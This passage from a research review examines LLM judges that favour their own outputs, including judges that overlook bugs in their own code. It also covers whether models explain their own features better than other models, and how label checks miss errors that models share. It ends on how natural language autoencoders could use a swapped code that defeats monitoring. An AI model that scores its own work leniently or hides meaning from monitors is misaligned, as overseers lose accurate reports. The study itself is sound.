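| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
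| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them near the top, which can happen when a judge scores everything harshly. Qwen scored its own answers generously, but most were still too weak to beat the competition. The other judges already put Opus's answers in about second place, so Opus could raise them by only about one place on the ranking measure, and it raised them by nearly that much. Its 0.97 on that measure therefore doesn't show that it is less biased than Terra.

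Comparing ranks for the same answer is the best of the three measures because it controls for the quality of the judge's own answers. But it uses the other judges' average rank as the correct one. A model that favors short answers for doctors will both write them and rank them highly. Whether that is a bias depends on what doctors need, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

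These studies strongly suggest that some but not all judges favor themselves. The effect depends heavily on the judge and the task. The code results are the most convincing because they don't rely on anyone's opinion of quality.

### Preference for familiar text

A judge might favor its own text because it detects the author. Or it might favor any text that it finds unsurprising, and its own text usually surprises it least. Researchers measure surprise by perplexity:

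perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ))

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens, based on all the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue for the familiarity explanation. They used a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' responses. When people preferred GPT-4's response to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other response, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. (Some of that gap may be noise. People chose GPT-4's response in 88% of these comparisons, so many of the rest could have been close calls.)

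The team then grouped pairs of responses by how much they differed in perplexity. Most of the open models they tested favored the more predictable response more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most also chose their own responses about as often as other models' responses, as the familiarity explanation predicts. But the team could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference.

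Later results suggest that familiarity only partly explains self-preference. If it were the full explanation, self-preference should disappear among texts that a judge finds equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues looked at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. Judges showed no sign of self-preference there when checking simple instructions, but on code they were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook failures in their own output as in unrelated models' output. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found only a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. The judge favored English answers even when they did not have lower perplexity.

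*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge that it or another model wrote a text changed the score it gave. Familiarity can't explain this, because the text was identical. In the medical study, however, showing the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Names evidently matter to some judges, but most of the preference in that study was present without them.

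### Whether models can recognize their own writing

The recognition explanation requires judges to identify their own text, and the evidence that they can is mixed. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models write 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500, then asked the models to pick each text's author from a list of the ten. They were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written 40% of the texts. In their explanations, the models often associated good writing with those two families, which may be why they named them so often.

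Just asking each model whether it had written a text worked no better. Average accuracy was 82% for the short texts and 72% for the long ones, while a model that always said no would have been right 90% of the time.

These results conflict less with GPT-4's 73.5% than they appear to, because choosing between two summaries of the same article is much easier than identifying which of ten possible authors wrote a text. When Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4 one summary at a time, it almost never claimed to have written any of them, including its own. Models can also seem to recognize their own text when they are judging its quality. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one they judged best. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) finds that stronger models tend to recognize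 their own text better, partly because they claim text they judge to be good.

The strongest apparent evidence that recognition makes judges lenient comes from Pombal and colleagues, who asked judges whether they had written each output. Judges were 1.88 times as likely to overlook a failure in code they correctly claimed as their own as in unrelated models' code. For their own code that they failed to recognize, they were only 0.72 times as likely. Recognition could have caused the leniency, but a judge that mistakes faulty code for working code might both claim it and pass it for that reason. The difference was also much smaller on the other tasks. On simple instructions, the ratio was 1.16 for recognized outputs and 1.09 for unrecognized ones.

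Comparisons of base and chat models give weak evidence against self-recognition as the main cause of self-preference. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found the chat version of Llama 3 8B could recognize its own text across various tasks, while the base version did poorly. With the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues found strong self-preference in the base version and almost none in the chat version. If recognition were the main cause, the chat version should have shown the stronger self-preference. However, base models are weak judges, and poor judging can look like self-preference.

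The two mechanisms may also overlap. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes directions in a model's activations that track surprise and uncertainty about the next token. Shifting the activations along these directions strongly changed how likely the model was to say it had written a summary. If a model recognizes its text partly by how unsurprising it is, an experiment that removes familiarity will also weaken recognition. But most of the effect came from activations outside the summary, so the model's answer did not depend only on how predictable the summary was.

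### Preference leakage between related models

A judge model can also favor text from a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller base models on each large model's answers. The large models judged these students in pairs.

To compute the leakage score, the team finds the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student, then averages the results for both students. Suppose two students are equally good, and each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins. Each student then gets 38% from the other judge, so its average win rate is 50% and the leakage score is 12/50, or 24%.

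| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The judges had not written the answers they were judging, so recognizing their own exact output can't be the cause. They might still have recognized a style they had passed on to the students. Smaller students produced more leakage, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because small models mainly pick up constantly recurring features, such as formatting.

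GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased judges despite their near-zero scores. The score compares judges with each other, so it would also be near zero if they had similar preferences. If shared training gave two scorers the same preference for familiar labels, both would appear unbiased in this kind of comparison.

Some explanations of activations carry a similar risk. The verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained kept the style of Claude's summaries, so a Claude model might rate their descriptions too highly. Using another company's model as the judge would be a sensible precaution, although that model might also have learned from Claude's writing.

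### From judges to feature labels

The findings apply most directly when one model writes labels and then rates them or chooses between them, because the judge studies used the same setup with longer texts. It is easy to create this setup by accident, for example by having an agent propose a label and then test it in the same conversation. The agent can then see that it wrote the label, so it doesn't need to recognize its own style.

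Scoring by prediction leaves much less room for favoritism, because the score depends on real activations. Even if the scorer strongly prefers the label "delays in public transport", it gains nothing by applying that label to a passage about an overdue library book unless it expects the feature to be active there.

Using one model for both jobs can inflate the score in another way. Suppose the explainer labels the lateness feature "late arrivals", and the model connects that phrase with overdue books and unpaid invoices. As the scorer, it will then predict correctly and the label will pass, but a person reading the label will think of trains and guests. The error here comes from a connection that people don't make, rather than from the model favoring its own label. Gemma and Gemini similarly both connected "lack" with short answers.

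The inference from judges to the explainer and the subject is weaker. An explainer usually reads web passages, most of them written by people, rather than its own output, so even a copy of the subject has nothing to recognize. There are exceptions, because researchers sometimes base labels on words that a feature makes the subject produce, and a growing share of web text comes from models. But a word list gives few clues to its author, and a web page that the explainer happened to write doesn't show who wrote the label.

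Familiarity applies better to feature labels than self-recognition does, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the text. A scorer that prefers predictable wording could favor a label written by itself, another model or a person. Models with similar training should also find many of the same labels predictable, so models from different companies could share the bias. Even very short labels could be affected. A model is unlikely to identify the author of four words when it usually can't identify the author of 500, but it can find one four-word label far more predictable than another.

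The preference for low-perplexity text is also connected to concept projection. The probability a model gives a label after reading the passages is roughly P(label | passages), the posterior in Bayes' rule. A judge that favors low-perplexity labels therefore favors the label it would have written itself. This helps if the judge's expectations suit the subject, but otherwise the judge will tend to accept the same projections it would have made. Perplexity also depends on wording, so an accurate label for an unusual grouping may have high perplexity just because there is no short way to say it.

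A bias toward familiar labels could do the most harm where models filter labels. Meng and colleagues, for example, used a model to remove weak labels before training their verbalizer on the rest. If the filter favored familiar labels, it would discard some that were odd but correct, and the verbalizer would learn that features usually stand for familiar things. Nobody has tested whether this happens. The evidence that familiarity biases model judges is mixed even in ordinary judging tasks, so for labels the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

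### An experiment that would test the step

A direct test would cross explainers with scorers, so that every scorer tests every explainer's labels. The main difficulty is holding label quality fixed. Researchers could start with features whose correct descriptions they know, perhaps by training a subject model on an invented grouping. People and models from several companies would label each feature. The researchers would then check the labels against the known grouping and compare only those of similar accuracy and length. For example, the labels "delays in public transport" and "unpaid bills and overdue books" might each cover half of what activates a lateness feature.

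For two models, A and B, let pass(A, B) be the share of B's wrong labels that A accepts as a scorer. Then

same-model effect = ½ · [pass(A, A) − pass(A, B) + pass(B, B) − pass(B, A)]

Suppose A accepts 60% of its own wrong labels and 45% of B's, while B accepts 55% of its own and 50% of A's. Each model accepts its own wrong labels more often than the other's, A by 15 percentage points and B by 5, so the average effect is 10 points. If A is a lenient scorer, both of its acceptance rates rise and the difference between them stays the same. If A writes unusually persuasive labels, both scorers accept more of them, which raises A's difference, lowers B's, and leaves the average unchanged. With 400 wrong labels from each explainer, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so a 10-point effect would be easy to detect.

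Further changes to the setup could separate the possible causes:

| Change | If scorers recognize authors | If scorers prefer familiar wording | If models share a concept or mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach false authors' names | Scorers favor labels that carry their own name | No change | No change |
| Compare only labels with equal perplexity | Effect mostly remains | Effect shrinks | Effect mostly remains |
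| Have another model reword every label | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks | Effect remains |
| Use a scorer related to the explainer | Effect mostly disappears | Effect partly remains | Effect partly remains |

Rewording answers has reduced self-preference in ordinary judging. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same style, the self-preference of a base Llama 8B judge fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Reworded feature labels would have to keep exactly the same meaning, which is difficult when a label is only a few words long.

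Each scorer should both rate the labels and use them to predict activations. If a model favors its own labels only in the ratings, preference is the likely cause. If it also predicts better from its own labels than from others, and people given the same labels don't, the model is probably finding information in its labels that people can't see.

To test the link between explainer and subject, the team would need a second experiment in which every explainer labels features from every subject. People would write half of the passages, and the subject would write the other half. Recognition could only matter for the subject's own passages, so an advantage or bias that appeared equally with human text would need another explanation. Because this experiment would measure label accuracy, the team would have to give every explainer the same features and passages instead of matching the labels for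 quality.

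## Whether similarity makes an explainer more accurate

Shared training can also make an explainer more accurate. Two main arguments support this, and if both are right, the explainer most similar to the model it explains may be the best one available.

One reason similarity might help is that the explainer is more likely to share the subject's concepts. If the subject treats everything overdue as one topic, an explainer that does the same is more likely to write "things past their due time" than "delays in public transport". The experiments with invented people support this, since verbalizers described the subject's odd facts far better after learning the same facts. A verbalizer copied from the subject has a further advantage, because its later layers already turn activations like the subject's into words.

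The other argument is that the world limits how much good models can differ. Late trains really have a lot in common, and any model that predicts text well has to learn that. Models would then share expectations because the expectations are accurate, and agreement between two models would be good evidence even if they had learned from the same web pages.

### Whether models converge on one picture of the world

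In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models improve, their activations become more alike and approach a single statistical model of the world, even when their designs and training data differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but adds that researchers do not agree on what the models are converging to.

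The original trend relied on counting shared neighbors. For each text x in a collection, researchers list the k texts whose activations are closest to it in model A, and do the same for model B:

overlap = average over x of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

If k is 10 and the two models typically share four neighbors, the overlap is 0.4. With 1,000 texts, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of texts at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making models deeper or wider can raise similarity scores even when the models have no more in common. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling which input went with which. This removed most of the apparent convergence on the whole-arrangement measures. Agreement about which inputs were neighbors remained,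 even between models trained on different kinds of data, but the distances to those neighbors did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two groups of measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

The vocabulary argument needs more than shared neighbors. Two models could both place late trains near overdue books, even if one has a single feature for both and the other has a separate feature for each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, finds better support for weak universality, where models develop similar algorithms and patterns, than for strong universality, where the representations themselves converge.

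Convergence also doesn't have to be convergence on the truth. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) draws on an earlier mathematical result that shows why. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token y from its final activation h(x), using a fixed list of weights w for each token. For any two tokens y and y₀,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = (w_y − w_y₀) · h(x)

Now suppose a second model, with activations h′ of the same length, gives exactly the same probabilities. Writing this equation for enough tokens, and collecting the weight differences into matrices W and W′, gives

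W h(x) = W′ h′(x), so h′(x) = W′⁻¹ W h(x)

as long as W′ has an inverse. One fixed matrix therefore converts the first model's final activations into the second's. The derivation requires the two models to make the same predictions, but the predictions can be false. Two models that both credit Einstein with a quotation he never wrote will match as well as two models that both know better.

Agreement between image models and text models is better evidence that they reflect the real world than agreement among text models alone, because photographs do not contain the misconceptions of web text. But it mostly concerns things that photographs can show. It gives little reason to trust a shared expectation about who said something or whether a medical claim is well supported.

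### Features that recur across models

A more direct test of the vocabulary argument is whether separately trained models have the same features. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected five models from different developers, including a Llama and a Qwen model, through a shared space. Each model has its own adapter, a small set of weights that converts its activations into the shared coordinates and back. The team then trained a single autoencoder on the shared space, with 32 of its 32,768 features able to be active at once. When two models read the same text, about 24 of their 32 active features were the same, while random sets would have almost none in common. The shared features included one for cardinal numbers and one for nationalities.

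Some of that agreement comes from the adapters' training, which rewarded them for giving the same text the same coordinates. Kim and colleagues also selected the models, first checking whether a simple linear map could match each candidate's activations to those of a Llama model. The map found the right text among 4,096 at least 90% of the time for candidates that passed, and at most 5% of the time for those that failed. The models that failed may have different concepts, or concepts that a linear map cannot translate.

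Features can fail to recur even within one model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or, in a smaller group, almost never. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them had little effect on GPT-2's predictions.

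Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. Similarity between the explainer and the subject is unlikely to help much with such features, because the divisions depend partly on the autoencoder's random starting point. An explainer could share all the subject's concepts and still have no concept for an arbitrary slice of that region.

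### Explaining features without training

If a model's later layers can already interpret a feature's direction, the model might be able to describe its own features without extra training. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, tried this mainly with Gemma 2B. They asked it for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the activation at X with a feature's direction, scaled to a chosen strength. Two earlier methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, had done much the same with ordinary activations. If the strength was too low, the model gave contradictory answers, and if it was too high, the answers were so general that they would fit almost any word.

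A Llama model judged that slightly over half of the self-explanations agreed with the features' Neuronpedia labels. The team then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. Under a lenient standard, only the self-explanation was right in 33 cases and only the Neuronpedia label in nine. Under a stricter standard, those counts were 20 and 21, respectively. The Neuronpedia labels were a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few passages per feature.

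One feature was active on words starting with "Char". Gemma sometimes described it as a gift, apparently because of "charity", and sometimes as something pleasant or charming. This looks like concept projection by a model describing itself, since Gemma gave a meaning to a feature that tracked spelling. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that self-explanations and ordinary labels fail in different ways, and suggest that researchers read both.

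### Training models to explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have privileged access, meaning that they can describe their own internals better than other models trained for the same task can. Their main subject was Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each explainer to produce a feature's Neuronpedia label in answer to a question about the feature's meaning, with the feature's direction inserted in place of a word. When the explainer was Qwen3-8B or the larger Llama-3.1-70B, they added a projection, a matrix that converts the subject's directions into the explainer's coordinates. None of the explainers saw example passages.

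The team scored the descriptions in two ways. First, GPT-4.1-mini rated how well each description matched the reference label for 1,550 features that the explainers had not trained on. Second, a simulator model used each description to predict how active the feature should be on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100. The team also used the simulator to score descriptions of full activations, although the explainers had trained only on single features.

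| Explainer | Match with reference labels | Simulator score, features | Simulator score, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
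| Copying the label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

On full activations, the subject did far better than Qwen or the 70B model. It also needed less training. After training on 0.8% of the available features, it reached 89% of its final score, while Qwen reached 46% of its own much lower final score.

For labeling features, however, being the same model mattered much less. Two closely related models matched the reference labels as well as the subject did, and the aligned 70B model tied with it on the simulator score. When Li and colleagues repeated the label test with Gemma-2-9B as the subject, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57%, the subject itself 43%, and Llama-3.1-8B 34%. Some general skill that Gemma gained from instruction tuning seems to have mattered more than being the same model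 as the subject.

### Shared concepts or matching coordinates

Two models can have identical concepts and still be unable to read each other's activations. Suppose that one model's activations are always a rotated copy of the other's:

h_B(x) = R · h_A(x)

The rotation R keeps every distance and angle the same, so both models group texts in exactly the same way. But a feature in direction v in model A lies in direction Rv in model B. An explainer built from B that receives v without the rotation gets the feature in the wrong coordinates, so during training it has to learn the rotation as well as how to describe features.

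In the aligned 70B setup, Li and colleagues first trained the projection to turn the subject's activations into the 70B model's activations on the same web text. This gave the projection a better starting point but gave the 70B model no new concepts. The extra training closed 57% of the gap with the subject on full activations and 83% of the gap in matching reference labels. The remaining gap could come from differences between the two models' concepts or from imperfect translation between their activations.

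Qwen received no such help. On full activations, it did worse than copying the label of the nearest training feature. A failure to read the input explains this more easily than missing concepts do. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the subject's. But one of their two measures of similarity compares activations number by number, and the other applies the subject's feature directions to the explainer's activations without translating them. In the rotation example, both measures could be near zero even though the models have the same concepts. Qwen's score of 0.1% on both is therefore weak evidence about whether it shares Llama's concepts.

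The subject's advantage in reading its own activations shrinks when researchers put more effort into translating them for other models. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes adapters trained on about 469,000 short texts, then trained further with the verbalizer on questions about such texts. When Llama-3.1-8B read its own activations, its answers scored 0.286 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the reference answers. A Qwen model half its size scored 0.274, and one with 14 billion parameters scored 0.296. But these questions are about the text the subject read, so a verbalizer can answer them without grouping things the way the subject does.

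Meng and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the labeling task. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma verbalizer on its own features, then used a linear adapter to give it features from smaller Gemma models. On their broad test sample, it matched 18.2% of the reference labels for a 1-billion-parameter model, while that model's own verbalizer matched 17.6%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched 32.8%, while that model's own verbalizer matched 37.6%. A stronger explainer can apparently make up for being a different model when the subject is weak, but less so when the subject is more capable.

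### Predicting a model's behavior

Coordinates can't explain all of the advantage that Li and colleagues found. In their activation-patching test, the subject reads a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace part of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what. In their input-ablation test, the subject answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts what the answer would be without the hint. These are the shares of predictions that were entirely correct:

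| Test | Subject | Subject as explainer | Other model as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The explainers in the input-ablation test received only text, so they had no coordinates to translate. Even in the patching test, reading the activation helped little. Without it, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own outcomes, more than Llama did with it.

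A simpler explanation is that a copy of the subject can predict the subject's answers, including its mistakes, by working out what it would answer itself. If the subject would wrongly choose C without the hint, a copy will tend to predict C and be right. An explainer that would correctly answer B itself may predict B and be wrong. Sharing the subject's mistakes is a reasonable advantage in this test because the task is to predict what the subject does.

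Other studies have conflicting results on whether such an advantage is common. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behavior than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit. It reports that after Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on the same evidence about each model's behavior, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

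Some apparent successes can also be achieved without access to a model's internals. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reexamined a test in which models seemed to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input's initial word representations did at least as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access to a model's own internals is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

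### What the reference labels leave out

As in the tests by Meng and colleagues, a high match score partly measures agreement with the model that wrote the reference labels. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of the apparent failures to poor reference labels, 11% to the judge and 18% to features that were active too rarely to describe well. Only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer. In one case, a feature was active on phrases like "rather than", and the explainer correctly described contrasts and comparisons, but the reference label was about computational processes.

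The audit suggests that the trained explainers were better than their match scores imply, but it covered only cases where the explainer and the reference label disagreed completely. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reference labels are wrong and the explainer repeats 80 of them. The other 120 may get low scores, which would let an audit find them, but this kind of audit would miss the 80 repeated errors because they count as successes.

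The simulator score is more independent because it uses the subject's real activations. On that score, the subject's descriptions slightly outperformed the reference labels (45.1 against 43.3). However, the team had trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels too, so it may have learned to interpret words the way the labeler used them. A description could then score well and still mislead a person who reads the same words differently.

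### Why a shared blind spot counts as success

These experiments can detect some projection, because the simulator score falls if the test includes passages that the projected label leaves out. Comparing the label with the reference label is less reliable, because the original labeler may have projected the same concept.

A blind spot that the explainer shares with the subject is much harder to detect. The label "quotations from Albert Einstein" would score well, because the reference label probably uses similar words and a simulator with the same misconception would predict the activity correctly. A label that mentioned the false attributions would score no higher, and could score lower for departing from the reference.

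The experiments therefore measure most of the benefit of similarity but little of the harm. In the earlier invented comparison of a similar and a dissimilar explainer, a test that caught only projection would show the similar one making two-thirds fewer errors, when it actually made about a third fewer. The similar explainer is still more accurate with those numbers, but if similarity reduced projection less or increased shared mistakes more, that explainer could be less accurate without the test showing it.

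To measure how much a shared mistake reduces an explainer's accuracy, researchers could teach a subject a consistent falsehood and build two explainers, one from a copy saved just before that training and one from a copy saved just after. If the training was brief, both copies should have nearly the same coordinates as the subject, but only the later one would share the mistake. The researchers would then compare how often each explainer's labels revealed the falsehood, checking them against a record of what they had taught the subject rather than against another model's labels.

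## Whether the checks on labels catch shared errors

Researchers test labels against the subject's real activations, which do not depend on the explainer, and this is the best reply to the worry about shared errors. If an explainer gives the label "delays in public transport" to a feature that covers everything overdue, text about an unpaid invoice will still activate the feature, even if many other language models would give it the same label.

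A label consists of words, so something has to turn it into predictions before anyone can compare it with measurements of the feature. In most studies a language model does this, and sometimes a model also writes the test passages. Errors that the models share can go undetected at either step.

### Scoring a label against activations

In simulation scoring, which OpenAI's original method uses, a scorer predicts the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection scoring, the scorer only predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, researchers mark some words in each passage, and the scorer predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activated the feature.

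Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open labeling pipeline, estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that labels written by models resemble those written by people. This makes serious misreadings unlikely, though people and models could still make the same mistake.

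*Sparse Transformer* (2026) has a typical setup. GPT-4o mini describes the passages that most activate a neuron, then uses only that description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activate the neuron. Its average accuracy was 0.866 for a network designed to be interpretable and 0.565 for a small ordinary one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These scores may be too high because GPT-4o mini tested its own labels, but it did so for both networks, so this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

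A label's score can depend heavily on the scorer. Suppose an explainer labels the lateness feature "late arrivals" because it predicts a feature about trains and planes. One scorer applies the label literally, while the other applies it to anything overdue, as the explainer does. For simplicity, each passage has a single activation between 0 and 10.

| Passage | Real activation | Literal scorer's prediction | Like-minded scorer's prediction |
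|---|---|---|---|
| Late train | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight held up by fog | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Overdue library book | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Unpaid invoice | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Bus timetable | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Soup recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Simulation score** | | **0.54** | **0.97** |
| **Detection score, counting 5 or more as active** | | **4 out of 6** | **6 out of 6** |

The label fails with the literal scorer but passes with the like-minded one, even though most people who read it would never think of an invoice. Testing on too narrow a set of passages hides the error just as much, since even the literal scorer's simulation score rises to 0.96 without the library book and the invoice. More varied passages would solve this second problem, but the first requires a scorer who reads the label as its users will.

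Some tests use passages written from the label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each label to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. This test measures real activations, but only on sentences written from the label. If a feature for lateness in general is labeled "delays in public transport", the model will write about late trains, which do activate the feature, so the label passes. This kind of test can catch a label that is too broad but will seldom catch one that is too narrow, because the model is not specifically asked to write about other kinds of lateness, such as an overdue invoice.

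### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A high score might also be weak evidence of what the subject has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by labeling the features of networks with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each. One was the normal trained model, one was the model before any training, and two had random numbers in place of the trained weights, though one of these kept the trained word representations. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

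A control made from the trained model replaced every token's representation with fresh noise each time the token appeared. No feature could then respond consistently to a word, and the scores fell almost to chance. But in the largest model, the random networks' scores overlapped with the trained network's. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse.

A random network still converts the same word into the same numbers every time, so its features can respond to particular words, and a label like "the word *span*" may describe such a feature perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that a label can meet the input standard, by picking out the right texts, even when the subject has no learned concept for the label to name. It doesn't show that scorers accept wrong labels. Good scores on a trained model are also poor evidence that the explainer and the subject share concepts,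 since Llama shares none with the random network, which has learned nothing.

One reply is that features tied to a single word are easy to label and push up the average. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and a feature spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and generally stayed lower in the random ones. The trained models evidently had more abstract features, but the average score did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may find learned concepts in trained models, but they claim that a high average score does not establish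 this.

Random networks could also help measure projection. If an explainer gives a random network's feature an abstract label such as "regret over missed opportunities", the concept almost certainly came from the explainer. Counting such labels would show how often the explainer adds its own concepts, at least for features whose passages are scattered or confusing.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the subject intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In one version, though, each feature's direction could still move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Under realistic conditions, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered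 only 7% to 9% of these features while still explaining 71% of the variance. An explainer may therefore write an accurate label for a unit that the subject doesn't use.

### When the checker is a copy of the subject

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are the extreme case of shared training. The verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation, both start as copies of the subject model. If all three share a misconception, no part of the system has the information needed to detect it.

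In each training step, the verbalizer reads an activation h and writes several descriptions. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads each description z and produces an estimate ĥ(z). The verbalizer's reward depends on how close the estimate is:

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Training makes the better descriptions more likely and adjusts the reconstructor to do better on the same pairs. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style. Researchers then report how much of the variation among activations the pair recovers:

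reconstruction score = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Both copies take their starting style from Claude's summaries. To get these summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed Claude a passage and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the passage stops. Claude saw no activations, so its answers were guesses based on the text. This starting stage alone raised the reconstruction score to between 0.3 and 0.4, about half of its final value. Claude's guesses introduce unknown biases, which the team acknowledges but did not study closely.

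Suppose the subject is given a passage that credits Einstein with something he never said, and its activation encodes a quotation from Einstein. The verbalizer outputs "a quotation from Albert Einstein", and the reconstructor turns those words into roughly the activation that the subject has for such quotations, so the reward is high. The output "a quotation wrongly credited to Einstein" would probably have led to a worse reconstruction, because nothing in the subject's activation corresponds to the correction. Training therefore favors the description that repeats the mistake, which is also an accurate description of what the subject represents.

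A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean, either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves this with a change of code. Let σ be any rule that swaps descriptions one for one. If the verbalizer writes σ(z) in place of z, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before it reads, then

ĥ′(σ(z)) = ĥ(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = ĥ(z)

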